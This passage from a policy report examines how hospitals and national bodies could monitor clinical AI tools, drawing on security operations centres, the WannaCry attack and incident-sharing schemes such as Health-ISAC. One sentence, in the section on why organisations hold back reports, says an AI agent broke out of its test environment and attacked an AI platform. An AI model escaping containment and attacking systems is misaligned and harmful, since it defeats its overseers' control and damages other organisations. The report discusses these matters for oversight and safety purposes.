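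A **professional society** could run the centre. Doctors may trust warnings from their own society, and its members know which errors matter. But the society may depend on fees from the hospitals it compares or sponsorship from the companies whose tools it assesses. Participation is normally voluntary, so its data would tend to come from the more careful departments. A society with modest reserves might also word its warnings timidly if a vendor threatened to sue over lost sales. Published methods and legal protection for warnings made in good faith would reduce that pressure.

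**State.** A public body can include small hospitals and compel vendors to supply data. But it is less independent than it looks, because the British government wants the NHS to be the world's most AI-enabled health system and NHS England is developing the Safe Summarisation tool. A centre inside NHS England could come under pressure to keep a flagship product running. A regulator's remit is also limited. The MHRA cannot regulate products that do not qualify as medical devices, which could exclude some of the note-drafting tools that hospitals use most.

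Lipskiy and Flowerday suggest that a public health institute, a patient safety agency or an academic consortium host the centre. Public money would support the basic infrastructure, while purchase contracts and regulatory duties would oblige vendors to take part. Uttley would make vendors pay for independent audits by accredited assessors, who would share their reports with the NHS. Vendor-funded audits can still be independent if vendors don't choose the assessors, who would otherwise have a reason to be lenient.

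A publicly funded centre, independent of vendors and NHS management and with a legal right to vendor data, looks like the best of these arrangements for handling failures that hospitals share. It could contract a professional society to assess imaging tools. Hospital networks could also run their own centres and send their results to this one, which would bring in data sooner than building a national system from scratch.

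### Whether the centre should be able to order a stop

Suppose the centre finds that a sepsis alert has failed at 12 of 40 hospitals because of a laboratory update. If it orders all 40 to switch the alert off, 28 will lose a working tool. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the alert led to faster treatment for eight patients a week whose sepsis nurses would otherwise have recognised later. If the 28 hospitals are similar, switching the alert off there would delay treatment for 224 patients a week.

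A centre that can only advise avoids this mistake but risks being ignored, because a hospital may be short of staff or the person who receives the warning may be on holiday. Advice can still carry some legal weight, as voluntary guidance does.

A duty to respond would be a reasonable compromise for most faults. Each hospital would have to report within a set time, perhaps 24 hours for a dangerous fault, either that it had paused the tool or why it was continuing to use it. The centre would follow up with hospitals that did not answer. Compulsory stops would be only for versions that are dangerous everywhere and that local staff cannot make safe. A regulator should order these stops, with a legal process for appeal. Each hospital's on-call staff should keep their power to pause a tool immediately.

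The centre would take on some responsibility whatever its powers. A missed fault could harm patients, and a mistaken warning could deprive them of a useful tool or damage a company. The law would need to define the centre's duties to hospitals, patients and vendors. Liability law is unsettled even without such a centre. In a UK consultation described in Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group found the legal framework for liability insufficient or full of significant gaps.

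### Local duty and national oversight in the United Kingdom

Baroness Merron (2026), a UK health minister, told Parliament in a written answer on 11 March, *NHS: Artificial Intelligence*, that local NHS organisations are responsible for monitoring AI tools and supporting the clinicians who use them, within national rules. She said the government had made no single, central assessment of that support. National guidance was spread across regulations, clinical safety standards and documents on particular products, although the government was working towards a more coherent approach.

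There is a good case for making monitoring a local duty. A hospital knows when its laboratory changes a test, can ask nurses whether they still trust an alert, and can pause a tool the same night. It also has the patient records needed to find people at risk. If a national body held the main responsibility, a hospital might assume that somebody else was watching and neglect its own checks.

The main arguments for a national body are that a single trust can rarely recognise failures shared across trusts, and that it is expensive for every trust to test the same product. Existing national reporting does not meet this need. In the Airlock pilot, the MHRA found that staff and manufacturers underused its reporting systems, including the Yellow Card scheme for problems with medicines and devices. According to Mondaq's account of the consultation, many clinicians did not know that the scheme covered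 AI devices.

That consultation drew 761 responses and informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that MHRA convened to advise on new rules. The Commission found support for "a national reporting system for AI incidents", as quoted by the industry body techUK. In a wider programme of research with patients, staff and industry, MHRA (2026) found strong support for monitoring products after they enter use.

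MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) gives the Commission's aims as safe care, an AI-enabled NHS and a regulatory environment that attracts investment, aims that can conflict. The Commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that these include clearer, more standardised ways to share safety information, contracts that assign responsibilities between manufacturers and hospitals, and a national function for learning from experience. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* adds that regulators would be able to withdraw approval from products that stop working effectively and to penalise their developers.

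The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response sets out ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks on products after sale and a culture of safety reporting. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) says the response makes no immediate change to the law. The local duty that Merron described therefore still applies.

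A national learning function could become a centre serving many hospitals, or it could do little more than store reports of past incidents. To detect shared failures early, it would need regular figures from trusts, a register of the tool versions they use, and analysts with the authority to question vendors. Trusts could remain responsible for monitoring and stopping their own tools, while the national body would be responsible for comparing their results and warning them of problems.

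## The security operations centre as a precedent

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that continuously monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some SOCs cover many organisations at once. Thousands of SOCs exist and no two have exactly the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American nonprofit MITRE. England's health service has a national SOC that hospitals already use, and planners of a similar centre for clinical AI can study it.

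### How a SOC handles an attack

An invented attack illustrates the usual steps. At 3 a.m. somebody abroad logs in to a hospital's network with a nurse's stolen password.

1. The login system and the patient record system log what the intruder does and copy the entries to a central server.
2. A program compares the entries with detection rules. One rule raises an alert when an account logs in from a new country and then opens more than 200 records in an hour.
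3. A first-tier analyst looks for a harmless explanation. The nurse is on a night shift at the hospital, so she can't also be abroad, and the analyst passes the alert on.
4. A second-tier analyst finds out which records the intruder opened and whether he reached other accounts. A third tier takes the hardest cases and searches for intruders whom no rule has caught.
5. The SOC contains the attack by disabling the account and disconnecting any computer that the intruder controls.
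6. IT staff remove whatever he left behind, restore damaged files from a clean backup and check the systems before reconnecting them.
7. The team reviews the attack and changes the rules or procedures that let it get so far.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out most of these steps. The tiers are customary, and their boundaries vary. An NHS England job advertisement, *Senior Cyber Security Analyst*, describes a third-tier post in the team that monitors the English health service.

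A SOC never has enough people, so it should not simply handle incidents in the order they arrive. Nelson and colleagues would rank them by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on services and data, how far the attack has got and how easily the organisation can recover. They also warn that it is often very hard to work out the size of an incident. A team that examines only the computer that raised the alarm may miss the intruder on ten others. A hospital could make the same mistake with clinical AI by correcting one faulty note without looking for others.

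The SOC also needs permission to act. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that sets out the team's scope and authority. Nelson and colleagues say the organisation's policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. A hospital does much the same when it gives its on-call doctor standing permission to pause an AI tool.

### Speed, alert overload and staff

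Two measures describe a SOC's speed. CyberDefenders' *SOC operation best practice* defines time to detect as the time from the start of an incident until the SOC knows about it. Time to contain runs from detection until the incident can no longer spread. In the earlier example of the scribe that dropped allergies, the hospital took nearly three days to detect the fault and one hour to contain it, so a faster off switch would have saved very little time.

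*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI security in essential services such as health care and energy. Its five criteria for judging whether an AI system is fit for such settings include the delay between detection and containment. An average of this delay leaves out incidents that nobody detects. MITRE also warns that badly chosen measures can encourage harmful practices. For example, if managers judge analysts by how fast they close alerts, the analysts may close some alerts about real attacks.

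The volume of data makes this temptation stronger. The English health service's SOC processes more than 33 billion security signals a day, according to NHS England's *Cyber threat intelligence*. If its rules turned only one signal in ten million into an alert, analysts would get 3,300 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, those would fill about 69 eight-hour shifts. Software therefore has to combine related signals and discard nearly all of them, and staff have to keep adjusting the rules. As with a hospital's control charts, a rule that produces fewer false alarms may also miss more real problems.

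Round-the-clock cover is also expensive, because one desk needs 168 hours of work a week. If a full-time analyst works 37.5 hours a week and is away for a sixth of the year, the desk needs between five and six people. *SOC operations*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2025 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 79% of SOCs ran day and night and 69% still relied on manual reporting.

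MITRE considers staffing one of a SOC's biggest challenges and treats turnover as inevitable, so it advises teams to write down what people know before they leave. A job advertisement for the English centre, reposted on Jobijoba, offers an extra 10% because of the labour market. This is decent evidence that analysts are hard to hire, but it doesn't measure how many attacks tired analysts miss.

### One SOC for many organisations

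Sharing a SOC spreads the cost of those five or six people. MITRE describes several arrangements, and most have a plausible equivalent for clinical AI.

| Type of SOC | How it divides the work | Possible equivalent for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Additional duty | Staff with other jobs also handle security | A small hospital's IT manager checks its AI tools |
| Centralised | One team serves one organisation | A large hospital's monitoring team watches all its tools |
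| Federated | Several SOCs share a parent but mostly work independently | Each hospital in a network monitors its own tools |
| Coordinating | One SOC coordinates the SOCs beneath it | A central team compares figures from the hospitals' own teams |
| National | One SOC works to protect a whole country | A national centre warns every hospital that uses a faulty version |
| Managed service | An outside provider does the work for a fee | A company monitors tools for hospitals without specialists |

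The coordinating model looks like the best fit, because hospitals have to keep their own monitoring to find local faults. Small hospitals without a team of their own would need something closer to a managed service.

Nelson and colleagues explain that a shared provider may detect an attack sooner than its customers could because it can connect events at different organisations. What it learns from the first victim may also protect the others. They want the contract to settle whether the provider may share anonymised details with other customers and whether it may switch off a service without asking. A hospital would need to settle the same two questions with anyone who monitored its AI tools.

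### WannaCry in the English health service

WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software used to lock computers and demand payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The English health service was not its specific target, but the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts and infected 595 GP practices, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

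Staff could not open patient records or send test results, and five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had it cancelled. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but nobody counted the ambulances that had to drive further.

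WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 80 trusts. The other 46 reported no infection but still suffered disruption. Some caused disruption themselves by shutting down email and other systems as a precaution, because no central advice had reached them early enough. Others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust.

NHS Digital, which then ran national IT services, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install a fix that Microsoft released in March. But national bodies had no formal way to check which trusts had done so. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts. All 88 failed, but it could not order any of them to improve. Some MRI scanners ran an old version of Windows that trusts could not update themselves, and the manufacturers often gave poor support.

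The response took most of a day to organise. Trusts began to report problems in the late morning, and NHS England's emergency team first heard about them at 1.06 p.m. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and took charge at 6.45 p.m. The Department of Health had a plan but had never tested it locally, so trusts rang NHS England, NHS Digital and the police. With email down in many places, staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. That evening a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

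### The national centre since the attack

By 2019, NHS Digital described its Cyber Security Operations Centre (CSOC) as a central source of intelligence and a single point of coordination. The main technical change was a sensor on each computer. According to the UK government's *Securing Cyber Resilience in Health and Care progress update 2019* (2019), Microsoft's security software gave the CSOC a national view of suspicious activity and showed whether individual machines had the latest fixes. For those machines, the centre no longer had to write to a trust and rely on it to reply.

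Coverage has grown from the 1.9 million devices with the sensor reported in slides on the website of BCS, the British computing society. NHS England's *Cyber Security Operations Centre (CSOC)*, last edited in September 2026, reports more than 2 million. Day and night, the centre monitors these devices, NHS email, the network that connects health and care sites, and nationally hosted services. Its threat hunters, who look for intruders that the ordinary rules miss, investigate over 2,000 queries a day. It protects more than 400 organisations, according to the NHS's *Cyber and data security*.

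Trusts still have to install the sensors, write their own incident plans and telephone the CSOC when something goes wrong. They also need to keep local logs and learn what normal activity looks like on their own networks, as NHS England's *Security monitoring* advises. Local knowledge matters because central analysts cannot know the systems, key people and procedures of more than 200 trusts. Socura's *NHS Foundation Trust* makes this point about the centre when NHS Digital ran it. Socura has an interest in the argument because it sells monitoring to trusts, but the argument is probably right.

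The centre also has better means of following up its warnings. Slides published by UKAuthority describe a process for tracking whether trusts have fixed the problems named in the most serious alerts, along with regulatory powers over trusts. Both address weaknesses that the National Audit Office found. It is harder to tell whether they work, because the audit covers events only up to September 2017. The later figures for devices, signals and queries show how much the centre monitors, but not how quickly it detects or contains an attack.

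The European Union's 2025 action plan on hospital cybersecurity also includes a support centre for hospitals within ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The English centre is the more useful precedent because it has operated for years, whereas the action plan only describes what a centre should do.

### An update that silences an alert in 30 hospitals

An invented example shows how a SOC-like process for clinical AI might work. Forty hospitals use the same sepsis alert and send hourly counts to a shared centre. The tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff at 30. At 1 a.m. on a Wednesday, the vendor installs an update in 30 of the hospitals that resets the threshold to 45. At those hospitals, the tool stops sending alerts about patients who score between 30 and 44, without crashing or showing an error message.

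On a normal night each hospital gets about one alert an hour. Between 1 and 3 a.m. the 30 updated hospitals would normally get about 60 alerts in total, but they get 18. If alerts arrive independently, that is more than five standard deviations below normal. The ten hospitals on the old version get 21, close to their usual 20. A nurse would have no reason to notice the drop, because a single hospital normally gets one alert or none in those two hours on about four nights in ten.

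| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 a.m. | First-tier analyst at the centre | Gets an automatic warning, checks that data are still arriving and sees that only updated hospitals have lost alerts |
| 3.20 a.m. | Engineer at the centre | Compares the settings and finds the new threshold |
| 3.35 a.m. | On-call doctors at two hospitals | Find patients who score between 30 and 44, look ill and have had no alert, which confirms the danger |
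| 3.45 a.m. | On-call clinician at the centre | Declares an incident, warns all 30 hospitals and calls the vendor |
| By 4.30 a.m. | On-call doctor and IT manager at each hospital | Decide whether to reset, pause or keep the alert, then tell the nurse in charge of every ward |
| 6.00 a.m. | Vendor | Restores the old threshold wherever it is still wrong |
| 8.00 a.m. | Analyst at the centre and each hospital's technical owner | Check that alerts have returned to their usual level |

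The centre never changes the tool itself. Twelve hospitals can change the threshold and set it back to 30. Another 14 cannot, so they pause the alert and nurses screen patients by hand. The other four have too few nurses on duty for that. They leave the alert running, since it still catches the patients with the highest scores, and each hour a doctor reads the list of everyone scoring 30 or more.

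Each hospital tells its own nurses what happened and what to do: "The sepsis alert has missed patients since 1 a.m. Check everyone with a score of 30 or more now." Later that morning, each clinical owner makes sure that someone has seen every patient the alert missed. The vendor has to explain why an update overwrote a setting that hospitals had chosen, and the centre adds a rule that compares thresholds before and after every update.

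The time to detect was two hours and the time to contain was an hour and a half. In those three and a half hours, the 30 hospitals lost about 74 alerts. If one in ten of those alerts would have been correct, about seven patients with sepsis were not flagged. A hospital working alone could also have found the fault, because its daily total would have fallen from about 24 alerts to about seven. But it would have had to wait for the day's total, and in a full day the 30 hospitals would have lost about 500 alerts, leaving about 50 patients with sepsis unflagged.

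The example favours the centre because the fault is sudden and large. If the update had removed only a tenth of the alerts, the combined count would have taken about 30 hours to fall three standard deviations below normal. The fast response also depends on hospitals sending their software versions and hourly counts, and on someone answering the phone at 3.45 a.m.

### What clinical AI could borrow

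Logging transfers to clinical AI almost unchanged. The English centre's most useful step was arguably to have computers report their own condition, including missing fixes, rather than rely on trusts to report it. An AI tool could likewise report its version, threshold and last update automatically, which would give a centre the register it needs to group hospitals by version without asking thousands of people to fill in a form.

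Rehearsal is another security practice that hospitals could apply to clinical AI. The Department of Health's plan for a cyber attack did little good in 2017 because trusts had never practised it. A hospital could write short plans for a few likely faults, such as an alert that goes silent, an alert that fires constantly and a scribe that leaves things out, then rehearse each plan one night with the real on-call staff. This would show whether the phone numbers work and whether the IT manager knows how to pause the tool.

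The case for a dedicated team to watch AI tools around the clock is weaker. Hospitals use sepsis alerts all night, but serious overnight faults may be rare, and employing between five and six people for each desk is expensive. An existing SOC could take on the first tier. Its night analysts already know how to check whether data are arriving and whether a version has changed, and they could call an engineer or a clinician when a rule fires. The specialists would then spend most of their time on slower work during the day.

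Shared expertise would help small hospitals most. A 60-bed hospital is unlikely to employ anyone who can interpret a vendor's release notes overnight, but 30 such hospitals could share one on-call engineer.

### Where clinical AI differs from cybersecurity

A SOC analyst can often find out within minutes whether a nurse really logged in from abroad, but it may take days to learn whether a sepsis alert was right, and years for a prediction of cancer. Security teams also have slow cases, because skilled attackers hide, and MITRE recommends hunting for them separately from routine alerts. A centre for clinical AI could also work at two speeds, with a fast desk watching versions, settings, missing data and numbers of alerts, and statisticians following accuracy over weeks or months. This division works well for a changed threshold, which anyone can verify at once, but it does not reveal a gradual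 loss of accuracy any earlier.

Most AI failures also have no attacker. SOCs reuse what they know about attackers because the same group may try the same trick on many victims. When a laboratory renames a test, it breaks one hospital's data feed but not its neighbours', so a warning may be of little use to them. Warnings about faulty updates are the important exception. The absence of an attacker makes the work easier in one respect, because nobody will hide or change tactics once the fault is noticed. Nelson and colleagues discuss SOCs that delay containment to watch an intruder, a dangerous choice on which they would consult lawyers first. With an ordinary software fault, the centre can warn everybody immediately.

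The two fields also differ in how early an event counts as an incident. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compared ten regulatory documents from Korea, the United States and the European Union, and found that safety reporting largely begins when a patient comes to harm, while vulnerabilities and security near misses often go through separate channels. If the 30 hospitals reached every patient in time, their silent alert might never enter the safety system. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which Nelson and colleagues use, includes events that put a system in imminent danger. Clinical AI would benefit from a definition that likewise covers events before they cause harm.

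An attack is still possible, and at 3 a.m. a sabotaged update could look just like a careless one. Nelson and colleagues list the compromise of a vendor's software as an example of an incident, and Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and update channels can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. The people watching AI tools should therefore work close to the SOC, or at least be able to phone it, and report any change that the vendor cannot explain.

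Containment is the most serious difficulty, because switching off a sepsis alert can delay treatment, whereas disconnecting an infected office laptop is usually just a nuisance. Hospital security teams face this problem too. During WannaCry, trusts disrupted care by shutting down systems as a precaution. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to agree criteria for containment beforehand, including how long a measure may last. An emergency workaround might be acceptable for a few hours and a better one for two weeks. Thapa and colleagues also call for safe fallback arrangements.

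For clinical AI, each tool's file should therefore list several ways to limit a fault, with a time limit and the staff needed for each. The four short-staffed hospitals in the example could keep a faulty alert running because a doctor was free to read the list of scores. If no doctor had been free, every option would have been bad, even with a plan written in advance.

Analysts would also need clinical knowledge. A security analyst can see that alerts have fallen by 70% but cannot judge whether a feverish patient with a score of 38 needs antibiotics. NHS England already includes clinical leads in the teams that respond to cyber incidents. A centre for clinical AI would need them earlier, because often only a clinician can decide whether an odd result is an incident. People who understand both wards and software are presumably harder to find than security analysts. An on-call rota of doctors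 and nurses from the participating hospitals would be cheaper than a permanent clinical team, and its members would know how staff use the tools.

The last difficulty is centralisation itself, because a centre that could change settings in 30 hospitals could also break a tool in all of them, by mistake or because an attacker had taken over its systems. Nelson and colleagues raise the same concern about security providers, which often have privileged access to their customers' networks. It would be safer to let the centre read the logs but leave the controls with each hospital. In the example, containment then had to wait up to 45 minutes for 30 separate decisions, which seems an acceptable delay. The centre could still have standing permission to tell the vendor to halt a rollout. That would have protected the other ten hospitals at no risk to their patients, because their old version was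 working.

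## Incident sharing in cybersecurity and in patient safety

The hypothetical hospital that paused its scribe on a Thursday night told the vendor and its own staff. But if 20 of the 60 hospitals using that scribe have the faulty update, doctors at the other 19 affected hospitals will still be signing notes with missing allergies on Friday morning. Unless those hospitals share a monitoring centre, somebody has to warn them. Cybersecurity has routine ways of doing this, but most patient safety reporting routes would not get the warning to the hospitals that need it.

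### How a warning travels in cybersecurity

Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) take in reports of attacks and software flaws, check them and coordinate the people who have to act. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm spread through the early internet, and many countries now have a national team. Suppose a researcher finds a security flaw in an infusion pump:

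1. The researcher tells the manufacturer or a response team but does not publish the details.
2. The team checks the report and asks the manufacturer for a fix. Carnegie Mellon's team normally allows 45 days before it publishes.
3. The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue.
4. The manufacturer releases the fix with a notice that quotes the number.
5. Each hospital checks whether it owns the pump and installs the fix.

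In cybersecurity, a CVE number links separate reports of the same flaw. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw numbered CVE-2017-0144, so anyone who found that number in both a Microsoft notice and a scan of their own computers knew that the two referred to the same flaw. Ordinary faults in clinical AI have no such catalogue. Three hospitals may file the same fault as "allergy missing", "incomplete note" and "medication error", and a search for any one of these phrases will not find the other two reports.

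Senders also need to control who sees a warning. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that security teams use worldwide:

- **Red:** only the people who receive it
- **Amber+strict:** only the recipient's organisation
- **Amber:** the recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know
- **Green:** the wider community, but not the public
- **Clear:** anyone

Finally, computers can read many of these warnings. STIX is a standard format for describing a threat, and TAXII is a standard way of sending the description. If one hospital reports an attacker's internet address in this form, another hospital's firewall can block it within minutes. For clinical AI, software could safely compare the version named in a warning with the hospital's inventory and call the technical owner if they match, but it should not pause a sepsis alert as easily as a firewall blocks an address.

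Shared vocabulary helps when reports are less tidy. In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added standard descriptions of attackers' methods to its incident form. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains that this makes it easier to connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated.

The newest part of the American system is a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026 because AI models can now find very large numbers of software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is meant to keep companies from duplicating work on the same flaws, and that engineers from industry and government decide which to fix first. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that it removes duplicate reports and discloses confirmed flaws through an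 existing platform at Carnegie Mellon. US officials want to protect hospitals, among other services, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. But Gold Eagle handles security flaws that AI discovers, which are a different kind of problem from an AI scribe omitting allergies.

### Health-ISAC and the value of comparing attacks

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which organisations in one sector exchange warnings about cyber threats. Health-ISAC, a nonprofit founded in 2010, serves health care. Its members, which include hospitals, insurers, drug companies and device makers, pay annual fees. They share attackers' internet addresses, samples of malicious software, newly found security flaws and advice on defence. Staff analyse the reports, send bulletins to members and alert individual organisations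 that appear to be exposed.

An incident-sharing body can identify patterns across attacks that individual victims may miss. Within a few months in 2024, ransomware hit OneBlood, a blood supplier in Florida, Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, and Octapharma, which collects plasma. That August, Health-ISAC and the American Hospital Association pointed out the pattern in a joint bulletin and urged hospitals to plan for losing their blood supplier. Most of the hospitals that received this advice had not been attacked and could not have identified the risk from their own logs.

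The benefit to patients is harder to establish. The number of bulletins shows how active Health-ISAC is, but the attacks they prevented are hard to count. Simply comparing members with other hospitals would also be misleading, since hospitals that can afford the fee probably have better security anyway. The case for Health-ISAC therefore rests on examples like the blood suppliers and on members' willingness to keep paying.

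### Why organisations hold back

Lawyers are one reason. A company that reports an attack may be handing evidence to its customers, its regulator or somebody who wants to sue it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk in the United States. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections:

- Companies that exchange cyber threat information with one another do not face antitrust liability for doing so.
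- They are not liable for monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- The public cannot obtain the shared material through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Federal agencies can use the material only for cybersecurity.

Business groups describe these protections as essential, but the evidence is mixed. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the effect on sharing appears to have been limited. The lapse was a weak test, however, because it lasted only about six weeks and companies had reason to expect that Congress would restore the law.

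Evidence also suggests that legal protection is not enough. CISA runs a free service that automatically passes threat data between computers. In a 2024 report, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the volume of data shared through the service fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, although the act was in force throughout. The fall was partly due to a large contributor leaving, so the service had evidently come to depend on very few sources.

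Members also hold back reports because writing them takes time when a security team is busiest, and because a member that contributes nothing still receives everyone else's warnings. Embarrassment probably matters too. After an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, AI companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says they often did so weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out.

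An incident-sharing scheme for clinical AI would need legal protection before hospitals' lawyers would approve it. It would also need a short form and useful replies to keep reports coming.

### The sharing law and the AI-ISAC in late 2026

The 2015 act lapsed when its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. Congress restored it in November 2025, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026 and renewed it on 3 February. The February renewal was retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A further extension expires on 11 December 2026.

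The House of Representatives has put a ten-year renewal of the cyber information sharing law into its annual defence bill, but the Senate version leaves it out. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) identifies Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle. Paul wants any long renewal to include limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. On 1 November, 35 business associations, some of them from health care, asked Congress to keep the House's version. The Senate had not begun debating its own bill by then, because a vote to start failed 50–46 in July (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026).

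The midterm elections have made the outcome harder to predict. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that Democrats will take control of both chambers, in which case Paul would presumably lose his chairmanship, but it also describes the future of the defence bill as uncertain. Another lapse would affect more than the ISACs, because Gold Eagle also depends on the act's protections, according to industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

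Even a permanent act would do little for the hospital with the faulty scribe. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) explains that the act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The statute ties both to unauthorised attempts to harm a computer system or to flaws that could help somebody defeat its security, so a careless update does not qualify. A report might qualify if the hospital suspected sabotage. Legal protection for reporting the same missing allergies could therefore depend on what the hospital believed had caused them.

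Plans for an information-sharing centre for AI have moved slowly. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about threats to AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC not tied to a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he did not know when the work would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

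A separate organisation based at Kennedy Space Center in Florida already uses the name AI-ISAC. It launched in October 2025, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). The technology industry's own ISAC would rather have the government use existing ISACs, as the title of IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* shows. That seems right for hospitals, because Health-ISAC already has their contact details and a body that covers every sector would know less about wards. But the proposed AI-ISAC would deal with security threats, so it probably wouldn't cover the scribe either.

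### Where a hospital can report an AI failure

A hospital that wants to report an AI failure outside its own walls has several routes, each with its own limits.

| Route | What it covers | Who must report | Whether other hospitals learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety organisation (US) | Any tool and any safety event, including near misses | Nobody | Perhaps, in later anonymous summaries |
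| FDA device reports (US) | Medical devices: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | Hospitals for deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers for all three | If they search a public database, or if a recall or safety notice follows |
| Yellow Card (UK) | Suspected problems with medicines and medical devices, including software | Nobody through the scheme itself, but manufacturers must separately report serious incidents | If the regulator issues an alert |
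| EU AI Act (not yet in force for these tools) | High-risk AI: mainly death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights | The hospital tells the provider and the authorities; the provider reports to the authorities | No general duty to tell them |

**Patient safety organisations (PSOs)** are the only one of the four routes that clearly covers the scribe. They are US bodies to which hospitals can report safety events with legal confidentiality. Under a 2005 law, the analysis that a hospital prepares for its PSO is privileged, so a patient's lawyer normally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The privilege does not cover the patient's record or reports that another law requires.

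A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) can study events from many hospitals and publish what it learns without identifying anyone. This works well for a yearly report on falls or drug errors, but less well for an urgent warning about a faulty version of an AI tool, because the hospitals using that version may belong to a different PSO or to none.

**The FDA's device reports** are compulsory but narrower. A hospital must report a death to the agency and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Manufacturers normally have 30 days. A scribe may not count as a device. Even if it did, the rash that is the worst confirmed outcome in the invented case is unlikely to meet the definition of a serious injury. The hospital could still report it voluntarily. The manufacturer would have to report the malfunction if a similar one could plausibly cause a death.

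In the United Kingdom, anyone, including patients, can submit a **Yellow Card** report. This makes the scheme the most open of the four, although staff underuse it. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may again fall outside the definition of a medical device.

The EU AI Act will normally give a provider 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if somebody has died. A hospital will have to tell the provider immediately. These duties will begin with the rest of the high-risk rules. Harm to health counts only once it has occurred, so near misses do not qualify. If the tool is also a medical device, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health is reported under the EU's device law instead. A hospital that discovers a missed cancer would therefore have to know the legal class of its software before it could work out how to report it.

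There are also less formal ways to share incidents. Joyce and colleagues describe user groups run by vendors such as Epic, and networks in which health systems compare their experience of AI. A doctor might well mention the missing allergies at one of these meetings. But it is awkward to accuse a vendor in its own forum, and the next meeting could be months away.

### What device reports reveal about AI

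Two studies have examined the reports that reached the FDA. In one, *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI itself. Another 148, just over a third, contained too little information to tell. A report can name the device and describe the injury in detail without recording what output the software gave the clinician.

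*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Of these events, 16% harmed a patient. Problems with the data entering the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of events. Mistakes in using the device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an incident form that covers only software faults will miss some of the events most likely to cause harm.

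Neither study can give a failure rate, because the database does not record how often each device was used. The database also over-represents visible faults, because staff notice a blurred image or a frozen screen but may miss a scan that the software wrongly labelled as normal. Jung and Son add that the FDA's codes are too coarse, with categories such as "computer software problem". To find every report of a changed alert threshold, an analyst would have to read the free text.

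### Harm goes to one agency and vulnerabilities to another

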